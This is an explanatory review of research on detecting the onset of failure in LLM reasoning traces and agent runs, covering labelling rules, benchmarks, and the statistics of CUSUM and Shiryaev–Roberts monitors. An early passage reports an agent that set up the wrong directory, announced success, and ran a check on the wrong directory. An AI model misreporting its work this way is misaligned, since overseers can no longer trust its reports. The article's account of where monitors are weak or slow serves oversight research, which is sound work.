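# Detecting the onset of failure in model reasoning traces and agent runs

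## What the onset of failure is and how a detector is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do many tasks that take many steps. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and as agents they use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, until they mark the task as finished. Either kind of work can go wrong partway through, and the model may continue anyway. A check of the final result may catch the failure, but only after the time and money have been spent. Research on detecting the onset of failure aims to raise an alarm while the model is still producing its output, without stopping too many attempts that would have succeeded. Much of the mathematics comes from industrial quality control, where engineers need to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment.

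*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent built on Google's Gemini model had to create a directory at /srv/shared and set access rules on it. The agent first tried sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error because the machine had no sudo. It then wrote a line with two commands, the first creating the directory without sudo and the second using sudo to add a user group. The same error came back, and the agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to write there. The shell runs the second command on such a line only if the first has succeeded, so the error was evidence that the directory now existed. The agent then built a copy under its home directory, applied the access rules to the copy, announced that it had set up the shared directory, and ran a check that listed the rules on the wrong directory.

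An agent run is a model's whole attempt at a task, and each turn of reasoning plus action is a step. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and its steps may be paragraphs or single tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time). A monitor is a program that reads a trace or run as it unfolds and may raise an alarm at some step. The onset is the first step at which the trace or run has gone wrong. Most of the scoring depends on where that step is, and researchers use quite different rules to locate it.

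### Where a failure begins

For ordinary text, the rule can be simple. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines onset as the first token that a human annotator marked as hallucinated, meaning unsupported. A text with no such token has no onset.

Reasoning traces are long, so a model usually marks the onset. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split traces on competition mathematics into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro judge each one, with human checks. They marked an onset wherever an invalid paragraph followed a valid one, so a trace could have several. Over 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace. They then sampled new continuations from the last valid paragraph, and in just over a fifth of the failed traces at least one continuation reached the right answer. They take this as a sign that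 many failures are recoverable. In the other failed traces, however, no sampled continuation succeeded, so either the problems were too hard for this small model (1.5 billion parameters) or the reasoning had gone wrong before the paragraph that the judge marked.

Experimenters can avoid the guesswork by causing the failure themselves. Who&When Pro, a benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses a looser rule. It instructs the agent to make an error at a chosen step and labels that step decisive if the run fails. This rule alone doesn't exclude runs that would have failed anyway.

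Injecting faults can leave signs of the editing, so a monitor that does well on injected faults may have learned to spot the injection rather than the failure. In one part of Who&When Pro, built on a text-game agent, no reasoning follows the faulty step, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one above, planted faults in real runs for *CatchBench* and found that a trivial check for signs of editing located one set of them perfectly. They did not count those results as evidence.

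Another approach works backwards from a natural failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a step in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step and later steps that followed correctly from it. The earliest decisive step counts as the onset. In practice, three experts read the logs and judged which step fitted the definition.

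Onset can also be defined as the point when the run became hopeless. In a second example from *Failure as a Process*, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, and the command failed without printing anything. The agent then built a website in the wrong directory. The annotators placed the decisive error at step 2 and "lock-in", the point after which they saw no correct recovery, at step 6. The first visible error came at step 23. Over 1,184 failed coding runs, half had made the decisive error by step 7, locked in by about step 12, and shown an outward sign by about step 16. In a run with exactly those timings, an alarm at step 16 is nine steps late if onset is the decisive error, four steps late if it is lock-in, and on time if it is the first outward sign.

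Lock-in in this sense is a reader's judgement about one run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the thing directly. They rebuilt the state of the machine at many points in failed coding runs, restarted the agent from each point repeatedly, and counted successes. This estimates

V(h_t) = Pr[the run succeeds | everything up to step *t*, with the remaining step budget].

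Their point of no return is the first step from which the upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 0.15. Finding it took an average of 331 restarts per run. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated robots with only four restarts per probe. That is a small sample, since a state with a 40% chance of success produces four failures in a row about 13% of the time. The paper also leaves out points of no return late in the episode, because a late restart can fail just by running out of steps.

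### Failures without an onset, and labels that don't agree

Not every failed run has a clear onset. In 30 of the 47 failed runs for which Shen and colleagues measured restart curves, no single drop accounted for half of the total loss in the chance of success. The chance fell over many steps, so choosing one step as the onset imposes a sharp boundary on a gradual decline. The agent also failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 tasks in the pool, so its runs on those tasks had no healthy beginning from which to decline.

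A run can also contain errors and still succeed. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error, so a monitor that stopped every run at its first error would have stopped most of the successful ones.

Even when a failure plausibly has an onset, people struggle to find it with the full log available. Who&When, a dataset Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, covers 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents share a task. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling it, and each was unsure of 15–30% of the labels. The best automated method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

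That second figure has since roughly tripled. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten methods alongside its own, and its best exact-step accuracy on Who&When was 45–47% with each of three recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of the gain comes from the models, since one of the 2025 methods, unchanged in outline, now reaches 29–30% with two of them. The results aren't fully comparable, because Luo and colleagues always supplied the correct answer to the task, while Zhang and colleagues by default averaged over trials with and without it. Long runs remain hard. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, the best exact-step accuracy with no answer supplied is 22–24%, and only about a third of the guesses are within five steps of the label.

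These accuracies need a baseline because labelled steps tend to cluster at one end of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds that always guessing the first step, or always the last, is a strong strategy on every benchmark it covers. In its pool of airline and retail tasks, the labelled step was on average 98% of the way through the run, whereas the largest drop in the coding runs of Shen and colleagues came at a median of 28%. Whether failures start early therefore depends on the kind of task and the labelling rule.

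Much of the difficulty lies in the labels, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three vetted experts independently marked every step of 289 logs, and they disagreed about which step induced the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about what a correct strategy would have been. Other papers report better agreement. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps, falling to 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* reached 0.78–0.94 on a similar scale, but they all started from a draft written by the same model, which probably raised their agreement. Some scoring rules have become more lenient in response. *DeFA* (2026) also counts guesses within one or three steps, and notes that Who&When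 Pro accepts several answers for some runs.

In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than single-label benchmarks suggest. The restart experiments suggest the opposite. Shen and colleagues gave the failed runs to four OpenAI models as judges, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest measured drop in the chance of success. At about two thirds of the labelled steps, the measured chance of success did not fall. The two newest judges each found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 labels that the team checked were at steps with no measured drop. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.18, which is enough to hide a small drop. But only 4 of 95 distinct labelled steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more, and noise of that size doesn't explain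 why the labels match the measured drops so poorly. The noise does limit the measurement, which in simulations recovered the exact step in only 28% of trials.

### What a monitor can read

A live monitor has less information than any of these judges because it can use only the run so far. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) divides the possible signals into the observable history and the model's internal representations. Xie recommends building on the history because internals differ between models and outsiders often can't access them.

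Token probabilities are close to that border. Before each token, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every candidate *v*. The entropy −Σ p(v) log p(v) is low when one candidate dominates and high when the probability is spread over many. Zhu and colleagues found that average entropy jumps at the paragraph where their judge placed the onset. Some commercial services don't expose these probabilities, so a monitor has to work from the text.

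A verifier score is a separate model's numerical estimate of each step's quality. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a related step-by-step reward and takes the step with the lowest value as the decisive error. This method is for finished runs. A live monitor needs a threshold instead, because a worse step may still come.

Telemetry is whatever an outsider can observe of a run, such as actions, tool results, timing and output length. It takes few resources to collect, but it can show no sign of a problem for a long time. The website-building agent produced no error message for the 16 steps before its failure surfaced. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates five points that a record may reveal: the origin of a fault, its activation, the first visible deviation, a later symptom, and the final breakdown. Telemetry often shows only the later ones.

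A second model can also read the run and judge it. In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and predicted whether the run had already locked in. It caught 18.2% of the runs that had when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. In the directory example, a monitor can't detect that a well-configured folder is the wrong one unless it is told which folder the user asked for.

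Finally, a detector can use internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. A small classifier can check these for signs of failure, but only someone who can run the model's weights can use this method.

### Scoring the alarm

Recall is the share of failing runs on which the monitor alarms. The false-alarm rate is how often it alarms on healthy output. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failing case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The best early-warning entrants in *CatchBench* had an average AUROC of 0.82 on coding runs and 0.65 on customer-service runs, across four prefix lengths.

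AUROC does not measure how soon a detector responds to the onset of failure. When computed over tokens, it gives the fortieth token of a false passage the same weight as the first, so a detector that responds late can still score well, as Itkin points out. It also averages over every threshold, including many that would trigger alarms far too often to be usable.

Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset to the alarm, and it can make a poor monitor look good. The usual formula records a delay of zero when the alarm comes before the onset, so a monitor that alarms at the first step of every run has a perfect delay. Delay is therefore meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate. Misses are a more common source of distortion. Suppose ten runs fail, each with 50 steps left after the onset. Monitor A alarms on two of them, 3 steps after the onset, and misses eight. Monitor B alarms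 on nine, 12 steps after the onset, and misses one. Averaged over detected cases only, the delay is 3 steps for A and 12 for B, so A looks four times as fast.

The correction is to count each miss as a delay equal to the whole remaining length of the run. A then averages (2 × 3 + 8 × 50) / 10 = 40.6 steps, and B averages (9 × 12 + 1 × 50) / 10 = 15.8. Itkin calls this the censored delay. In practice, the best hallucination detectors took 11–13 tokens on the onsets they caught, but their delays rose to 56–66 tokens when misses were included. Censored delay is a much better number to compare than delay on caught onsets alone, though it is somewhat arbitrary, since a higher cap on steps increases the delay counted for every miss even when the monitor is unchanged.

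Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the end of the run. It needs no onset label, so it is the practical choice for natural failures. It shows how much work an alarm could have saved, but not whether the alarm was early for a good reason. Some papers use the term differently. *Failure as a Process* measures lead time from the alarm to lock-in, and by that stricter measure the median was zero. The second-model monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they locked in.

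### False alarms per step and per run

A false-alarm rate is uninterpretable without its unit. Suppose a monitor alarms wrongly on a healthy step with probability *a*, independently at each step. The chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 1% per step and n = 120 steps, the monitor would interrupt 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%, of the runs that were going well. Keeping the false alarm rate for the whole run to 1% requires *a* = 1 − 0.99^(1/120), which is about 0.008% per step, or one false alarm in roughly 12,000 healthy steps.

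| Steps in a healthy run | Chance of a false alarm in the run, at 1% per step | Per-step rate that holds the run to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.020% |
| 120 | 70% | 0.0084% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.0020% |

Real steps are not independent. A monitor's scores at neighbouring steps usually rise and fall together, so its false alarms cluster in fewer runs and the per-run rate is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where a run triggers an alarm at every step or at none, a 1% rate per step is also 1% per run. A monitor's true per-run rate has to be measured by counting how many healthy runs trigger at least one alarm. The theory of quickest detection mostly uses the per-step rate, stated as the average run length to false alarm (100 steps at 1% per step), but someone deciding whether to let a monitor interrupt an agent needs the per-run rate.

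## The theory of detecting a change as soon as possible

The theory of quickest detection begins with a simplified picture of a run. At each step *n*, the monitor reads a number Xₙ, such as a verifier score or the entropy of a paragraph. Before the run starts to fail, these numbers come independently from a distribution with density f₀. From the onset of failure, at an unknown step ν, they come from another distribution, with density f₁. The monitor must decide when to raise an alarm using only the numbers it has read so far.

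The classical rules all build on the log-likelihood ratio of each observation,

Zₙ = ln[f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)].

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the number is more probable after the onset than before it. Its average is negative on healthy steps and positive on failing ones, so adding up the ratios can reveal a change too small to show at any single step. The first control charts, which Walter Shewhart designed for factories in the 1920s and 1930s, raised an alarm whenever one measurement fell outside fixed limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that ignoring earlier measurements can make small changes very slow to detect.

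### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, handles a simpler problem in which the data are either healthy throughout or failing throughout. It adds up the ratios, Sₙ = Z₁ + … + Zₙ, and stops when the sum crosses an upper limit, which means "failing", or a lower one, which means "healthy". Limits of about ±ln 100, or ±4.6, hold each kind of error to roughly 1%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, with independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the data are healthy or failing. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result and the later work of the statistician Tze Leung Lai.

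Wald's test works badly when a healthy run starts failing partway through. If 40 healthy steps lower the sum by 0.5 each, the sum is −20 when the failure begins, and 40 failing steps that add 0.5 each only bring it back to zero. In practice, the test would have classified the run as healthy long before then.

E. S. Page's CUSUM rule (1954) fixes this by throwing away negative totals:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0, and an alarm when Wₙ exceeds a threshold *b*.

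This gives the same answer as trying every possible onset up to the present, adding the ratios from that onset onward, and keeping the largest sum. It stores only one number, and it also estimates the onset as the step after the last reset to zero.

### Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule

Albert Shiryaev's approach, from the 1960s, puts a prior probability on the onset. In the standard version, a run that is still healthy has probability ρ of going wrong at each step. Let pₙ be the probability, given the first *n* observations, that the change has already happened. Then

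p̃ = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ,

pₙ = p̃Λₙ / (p̃Λₙ + 1 − p̃), where Λₙ = exp(Zₙ) is the likelihood ratio itself.

The rule raises an alarm when pₙ reaches a fixed level. Shiryaev proved that, with the right level, this minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. The right level depends on how heavily delay is penalised, and *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) proves that a heavier penalty makes the alarm come earlier. An alarm level of 0.95 means that at most 5% of alarms come before the onset, provided the prior and both densities are right. This limit applies to the share of alarms that are false, not to the share of healthy runs that trigger an alarm.

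The Shiryaev–Roberts rule drops the prior. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the posterior odds pₙ/(1 − pₙ), divided by ρ, approach

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Λₙ, with R₀ = 0.

CUSUM uses only the onset with the largest likelihood ratio, while Rₙ adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets. Λₙ averages 1 on healthy output, so Rₙ grows by one per step on average. If the rule alarms when Rₙ reaches γ, the average number of healthy steps before a false alarm is therefore at least γ. When CUSUM alarms, the exponential of its total is at most Rₙ, so a CUSUM threshold of ln γ gives the same guarantee.

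### Ten steps by hand

Suppose a score x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean moves from 0 to 1 at the onset. The log-likelihood ratio is then −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 0.5. The table shows a run whose onset is at step 4, with ρ = 0.02 for Shiryaev's rule.

| Step | Score | Zₙ | CUSUM, Wₙ | Shiryaev–Roberts, Rₙ | Posterior, pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
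| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 28.9 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 36.5 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 138 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 279 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 761 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the CUSUM statistic is just below the threshold at step 9 and crosses it at step 10, six steps after the onset. The statistic last reset at step 3, so CUSUM also correctly estimates the onset as step 4. Shiryaev's rule with an alarm level of 0.9 also raises an alarm at step 10.

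Shiryaev–Roberts, with a threshold of 100, alarms at step 8. Most of its lead over CUSUM comes from the thresholds. Both thresholds guarantee an average of at least 100 healthy steps before a false alarm, but CUSUM's true average is a little over 600 steps, according to a standard approximation that allows for the sum overshooting its threshold. A CUSUM threshold near 2.8 would give an average of about 100 steps and would also raise the alarm at step 8.

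Shewhart's method would have missed this change. To limit false alarms to 1% of healthy steps, it needs a limit of 2.33, and none of the ten scores reaches that. After the onset, each score has about a 9% chance of passing the limit, so detection takes around 11 steps on average. A CUSUM that averages the same number of steps before a false alarm detects the change in about six.

### What each rule is optimal for

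For a given average run length to false alarm, no rule has the smallest delay at every possible onset. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) therefore measured a rule by its worst-case delay, the longest average delay over all onset steps and all possible earlier scores. CUSUM's delay is longest when its total is zero at the onset. Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal by this measure in the limit of very rare false alarms, and Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that it is exactly optimal at every false-alarm level.

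Lorden's measure is pessimistic because it assumes both the worst onset and the worst earlier scores. *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) keeps the worst onset but averages the detection delay over the earlier scores, counting only cases with no alarm before the onset. Under this measure, a Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a suitably randomised starting value comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result as false alarms become rare. The exactly optimal rule at an ordinary false-alarm level remained unknown outside special cases.

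Tajer (2026) claims a general solution in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, a September preprint. The method describes a rule by the probability that it is still running after each possible history. It fixes a tolerable delay, finds the longest average run length to false alarm that this delay allows, and then searches for the smallest delay that gives the required run length. The near-optimal rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but their weights and thresholds can change at each step. For one family of yes/no observations, Tajer proves that the best rule is strictly better than every Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold, so in some short problems a fixed threshold is convenient but not optimal.

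The ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal in a different setting, where the change comes after a long series of false alarms and the monitor restarts after each one. That setting fits a service monitored for months better than a single agent run. Halme and Koivunen simulated a mean shifting from 0 to 0.5, with every rule tuned to an average of 1,000 healthy steps per false alarm. All the rules were slowest when the change came at the first step. CUSUM had the shortest delay in that worst case, while the others were faster for later changes. CUSUM's advantage on early changes could matter for reasoning traces, since Zhu and colleagues found most onsets in the first third of the text.

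### How short the delay can be

For any rule whose average run length to false alarm is at least γ, the worst-case average delay satisfies

delay ≥ (ln γ / D)(1 + o(1)), where D = ∫ f₁(x) ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the onset. The o(1) term vanishes as γ grows. An alarm needs ln γ units of evidence, and each failing step adds D units on average, so the delay is about (ln γ)/D steps. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both reach this limit to first order.

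Raising γ adds little delay because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. Doubling γ adds [ln(2γ) − ln γ]/D = ln 2 / D steps, which is 1.4 steps in the worked example, where D = 0.5. A weaker signal increases the delay much more. For a normal score whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, D = μ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay.

The worked example has an asymptotic delay of 4.6/0.5 = 9.2 steps. CUSUM needed only seven observations, counting the one at the onset, because the failing scores happened to average 1.29 instead of 1. The asymptotic delay also isn't a strict lower bound at such a short run length, since a CUSUM tuned to average exactly 100 healthy steps between false alarms would take about six observations on average. The formula predicts how delay grows with γ more reliably than it predicts the exact delay, which matters for the later experiments that compute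 the same bound for hallucinations.

If false alarms come at a roughly constant rate of 1% per healthy step, the average time to a false alarm is γ = 100 steps, and the monitor would interrupt about 70% of healthy 120-step runs. Cutting that share to 5% requires γ ≈ 2,340, and cutting it to 1% requires γ ≈ 11,900. In the example, these increases raise the asymptotic delay from 9.2 steps to 15.5 and 18.8 steps, respectively.

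That conversion relies on the constant rate, which holds approximately for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts on independent data. In general, a long average run length does not guarantee a low chance of a false alarm in the next *m* steps. For example, a rule that stays silent for 1,000 steps and then alarms almost at once has an average above 1,000, but it is useless from step 1,001 onwards. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) recommends limiting that chance directly at every step, given no false alarm so far. If the chance is at most α, the average run length is at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α. For 120 steps and 5%, that is at least 2,281 steps.

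### Where model output breaks the assumptions

Steps in a trace aren't independent, since a model writes each one in response to what came before. Suppose a monitor counts every score twice, as if the copy were new evidence. The CUSUM total then grows twice as fast, so a threshold of 4.6 acts like one of 2.3, and the guarantee drops from 100 healthy steps to about 10. Real dependence, such as that from overlapping text windows and repeated tool errors, has the same effect to a lesser degree.

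Lai showed in 1998 that the theory can be extended to dependent scores by using the conditional density of each score given all earlier ones. If the average evidence per failing step converges to a positive value, and some technical conditions hold, CUSUM still achieves a detection delay of ln γ / D to first order. The simple update no longer works in general, so Lai searched for an onset only in a recent window. For language models, Xie likewise suggests looking for a change in the conditional distribution of a monitored score.

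That distribution is hard to know, because nobody can write down the density of a verifier score given ten thousand tokens of context. But the false-alarm guarantee requires only that each healthy step's Λₙ average at most 1, given everything before that step. E-processes, a tool for setting alarm limits, use the same property.

The failing distribution is even harder to specify, since an agent can fail by looping, by working in the wrong directory or by relying on a false result. The generalised likelihood ratio handles this by considering a family of possible changes and using whichever fits the recent data best. A mixture rule averages over the family instead, and a plug-in rule estimates the change from a recent window and puts the estimate into CUSUM. According to Halme and Koivunen, having *d* unknown parameters raises the evidence needed from ln γ to about ln γ + (d/2) ln ln γ under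 standard conditions. At γ = 1,000, ln γ is 6.9. One unknown parameter adds about 1.0 to this, while ten add 9.7 and more than double the delay.

A classifier can also learn the ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of healthy and failing steps, its log-odds estimate Zₙ directly. The estimate will have some error, so the ln γ threshold comes with no guarantee until it is checked on healthy runs.

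CUSUM tolerates some error in the assumed change. With increments of x − 0.5, it will still detect a failure that raises the mean to 0.8, though more slowly. If failures raise the mean only to 0.4, the total drifts downwards and alarms come mostly by chance. A difficult but healthy task with a mean of 0.6 makes the total drift upwards, so CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. False alarms of this kind seem the worse problem for agents, since normal behaviour varies so much between tasks. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem for such cases by fixing the delay for a given failure and then minimising the rate of false alarms across the possible healthy distributions.

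Short runs leave little time for evidence to build up. *Failure as a Process* found about five steps between the median decisive error and the median lock-in. If a detector has those five steps and may raise false alarms in 5% of healthy 120-step runs, the asymptotic formula requires D of about 1.6 per step. The mean of a normally distributed score would then have to shift by about 1.8 standard deviations. Perhaps few failures are that obvious before lock-in. Many also have no abrupt onset, as Shen and colleagues found when they measured restart curves.

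### Errors that the model later corrects

The basic theory assumes that a change is permanent, but models often notice an error and fix it. Sokolov and colleagues distinguish three situations where this assumption matters. In the first, a late alarm can be useful even after the change has ended, as when a spill has already contaminated the water. In the second, an alarm is useless after a deadline, as with an incoming missile. In the third, the change lasts a long time but the monitor has to detect it within a short interval. When there is a deadline, they propose maximising the probability of detection within the window instead of minimising the average delay. This criterion suits an agent that is about to commit to an error, because an alarm one step late may be useless.

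They also show that several familiar rules follow from the same likelihood argument under different assumptions about how long the change lasts. These include CUSUM, its windowed version, and the finite moving average, which adds up only the last few log-likelihood ratios.

Their theory still aims to detect every temporary change, but a monitor that interrupts agents would often do better to ignore one. If the model in the worked example had corrected itself after step 7, the CUSUM total of 2.5 would have fallen by 0.5 per step on average and reached zero in about five steps, probably without an alarm. With a threshold of 2, the monitor would have raised an alarm at step 6 and stopped a run that was about to recover.

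A slower rule therefore has some value that isn't included in the delay formula. One could instead define the change as lock-in, so that only unrecoverable errors count. The "healthy" distribution would then include errors that the model goes on to fix. These may look the same as unrecoverable errors at first, which would make D small.

### How little one 100-turn dialogue can reveal

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested several of these problems in dialogues of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the right answer, so accuracy was known at every turn. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues twice, once with the full conversation history and once with a correct summary of the state instead.

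With the full history, the models got about 60% of the first five answers right but only about 10% of those after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. The decline began at once, so a monitor had no healthy period in the same dialogue from which to learn what was normal. Measures that don't need the right answer were little help. For example, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

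The summary removed this collapse and left only the changes in question difficulty that Şenol had scheduled. A CUSUM on average accuracy over 20 turns caught 6 of 18 such changes within 33 turns for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. These low counts were partly due to the monitor's design, which kept it from alarming before turn 40. A later version that read each answer directly caught 14 of 18 for Llama, but it also alarmed on 3 of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed.

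Şenol then worked out how large a drop such a monitor could hope to detect. Let accuracy fall from p₀ to p₁, average it over W turns, and pool *m* dialogues at the same turn. For a false-alarm probability α and a detection probability β, the drop must be at least

(z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW),

where σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) and z_q is the standard normal value with probability q below it. With p₀ = 0.8, a window of 20, α = 5% and β = 80%, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one dialogue, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for eighteen. These figures allow for only one look at the data. Splitting the 5% across the 67 turns from 34 to 100 raises them to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09.

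The formula covers only a threshold on the average, so Şenol also simulated the actual detectors. With a single dialogue, they detected the change within 33 turns 80% of the time only when accuracy dropped by about 0.5, but the scheduled drops were 0.1 to 0.3. Pooling six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 0.2, and pooling eighteen lowered it to 0.1.

A better detector would help, but the delay bound suggests that the main limit is a lack of information. The table below applies ln γ / D to right-or-wrong answers that start at 80% accuracy. It uses γ ≈ 1,950, which corresponds to a false alarm in 5% of healthy 100-turn dialogues. The delays are asymptotic and probably somewhat too long, as in the worked example.

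| Accuracy after the change | D per turn | Delay, one dialogue | Delay, six pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 269 turns | 45 turns |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 72 turns | 12 turns |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 34 turns | 6 turns |
| 0.3 | 0.583 | 13 turns | 2 turns |

Even a monitor given the right answer at every turn and both accuracies in advance would need around 70 turns to detect a fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6. This calculation assumes one right-or-wrong result per turn and doesn't depend on the models in the study, which are old and fairly small. A monitor would need fewer turns with a signal that separates healthy from failing steps more sharply. Şenol did not test whether token entropy is such a signal.

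Pooling runs can help an operator tell whether a system has become worse, but not which of those runs to stop. The evidence for it is also still limited. Six-dialogue averages caught all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma, but only four averages without a change were available to check for false alarms, two per model, and one of Gemma's set off the alarm. Even if neither of a model's two unchanged averages had set off the alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate would be 78%. With twelve unchanged averages and no alarms, that limit would fall to 22%.

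## Setting false-alarm limits from past runs

The guarantees for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts require knowing the healthy distribution, which operators rarely do. But operators often have a calibration set, a collection of past runs with known outcomes. They can use it to set a threshold that limits false alarms whatever the distribution is, as long as future runs resemble the past ones.

The method represents each run by its highest score, because a monitor with a fixed threshold interrupts a run exactly when that score exceeds the threshold. To set the threshold, the operator records the highest score from each of *n* successful calibration runs. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. Setting the threshold at the *k*th smallest recorded score therefore limits the chance of a false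 alarm on that run to (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). For example, with 99 calibration runs, using the 95th smallest score limits the chance to 5%.

This method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from ranks. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes for a monitor of two-armed robots. The limit applies to whole runs, so the operator doesn't need to convert it from a per-step rate.

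### Limits that hold on average or with high probability

The 5% in that example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The operator has only one, and its scores may be unusually low. With 59 successful runs, the operator can use the third-highest maximum as the threshold under the ranking argument. If the scores are continuous, there is a 43% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and about a 6% chance that it is above 10%.

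A stricter guarantee limits the chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate α and a probability δ, and asks that the true rate exceed α for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. The threshold is too low only if at least *k* of the *n* maxima lie below the level that a share 1 − α of successful runs stay under. Each maximum does so with probability at most 1 − α, so the operator takes the smallest *k* for which

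Pr[Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] ≤ δ.

Even the highest maximum is too low if all *n* lie below that level, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The calibration set must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 successful runs. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it gives 298.1, so the operator needs 299.

| Limit on false alarms per run | Successful runs needed, limit holds on average | Successful runs needed, limit holds with 95% confidence |
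|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

These are minimums, and a monitor calibrated on so few runs will miss many failures. With 59 runs and the stricter guarantee, the threshold is the highest score in any successful run, and the average false-alarm rate is only 1.7%. With 500 runs, the threshold drops to the 17th-highest of the runs' maximum scores, and the average rate rises to 3.4%, closer to the 5% limit.

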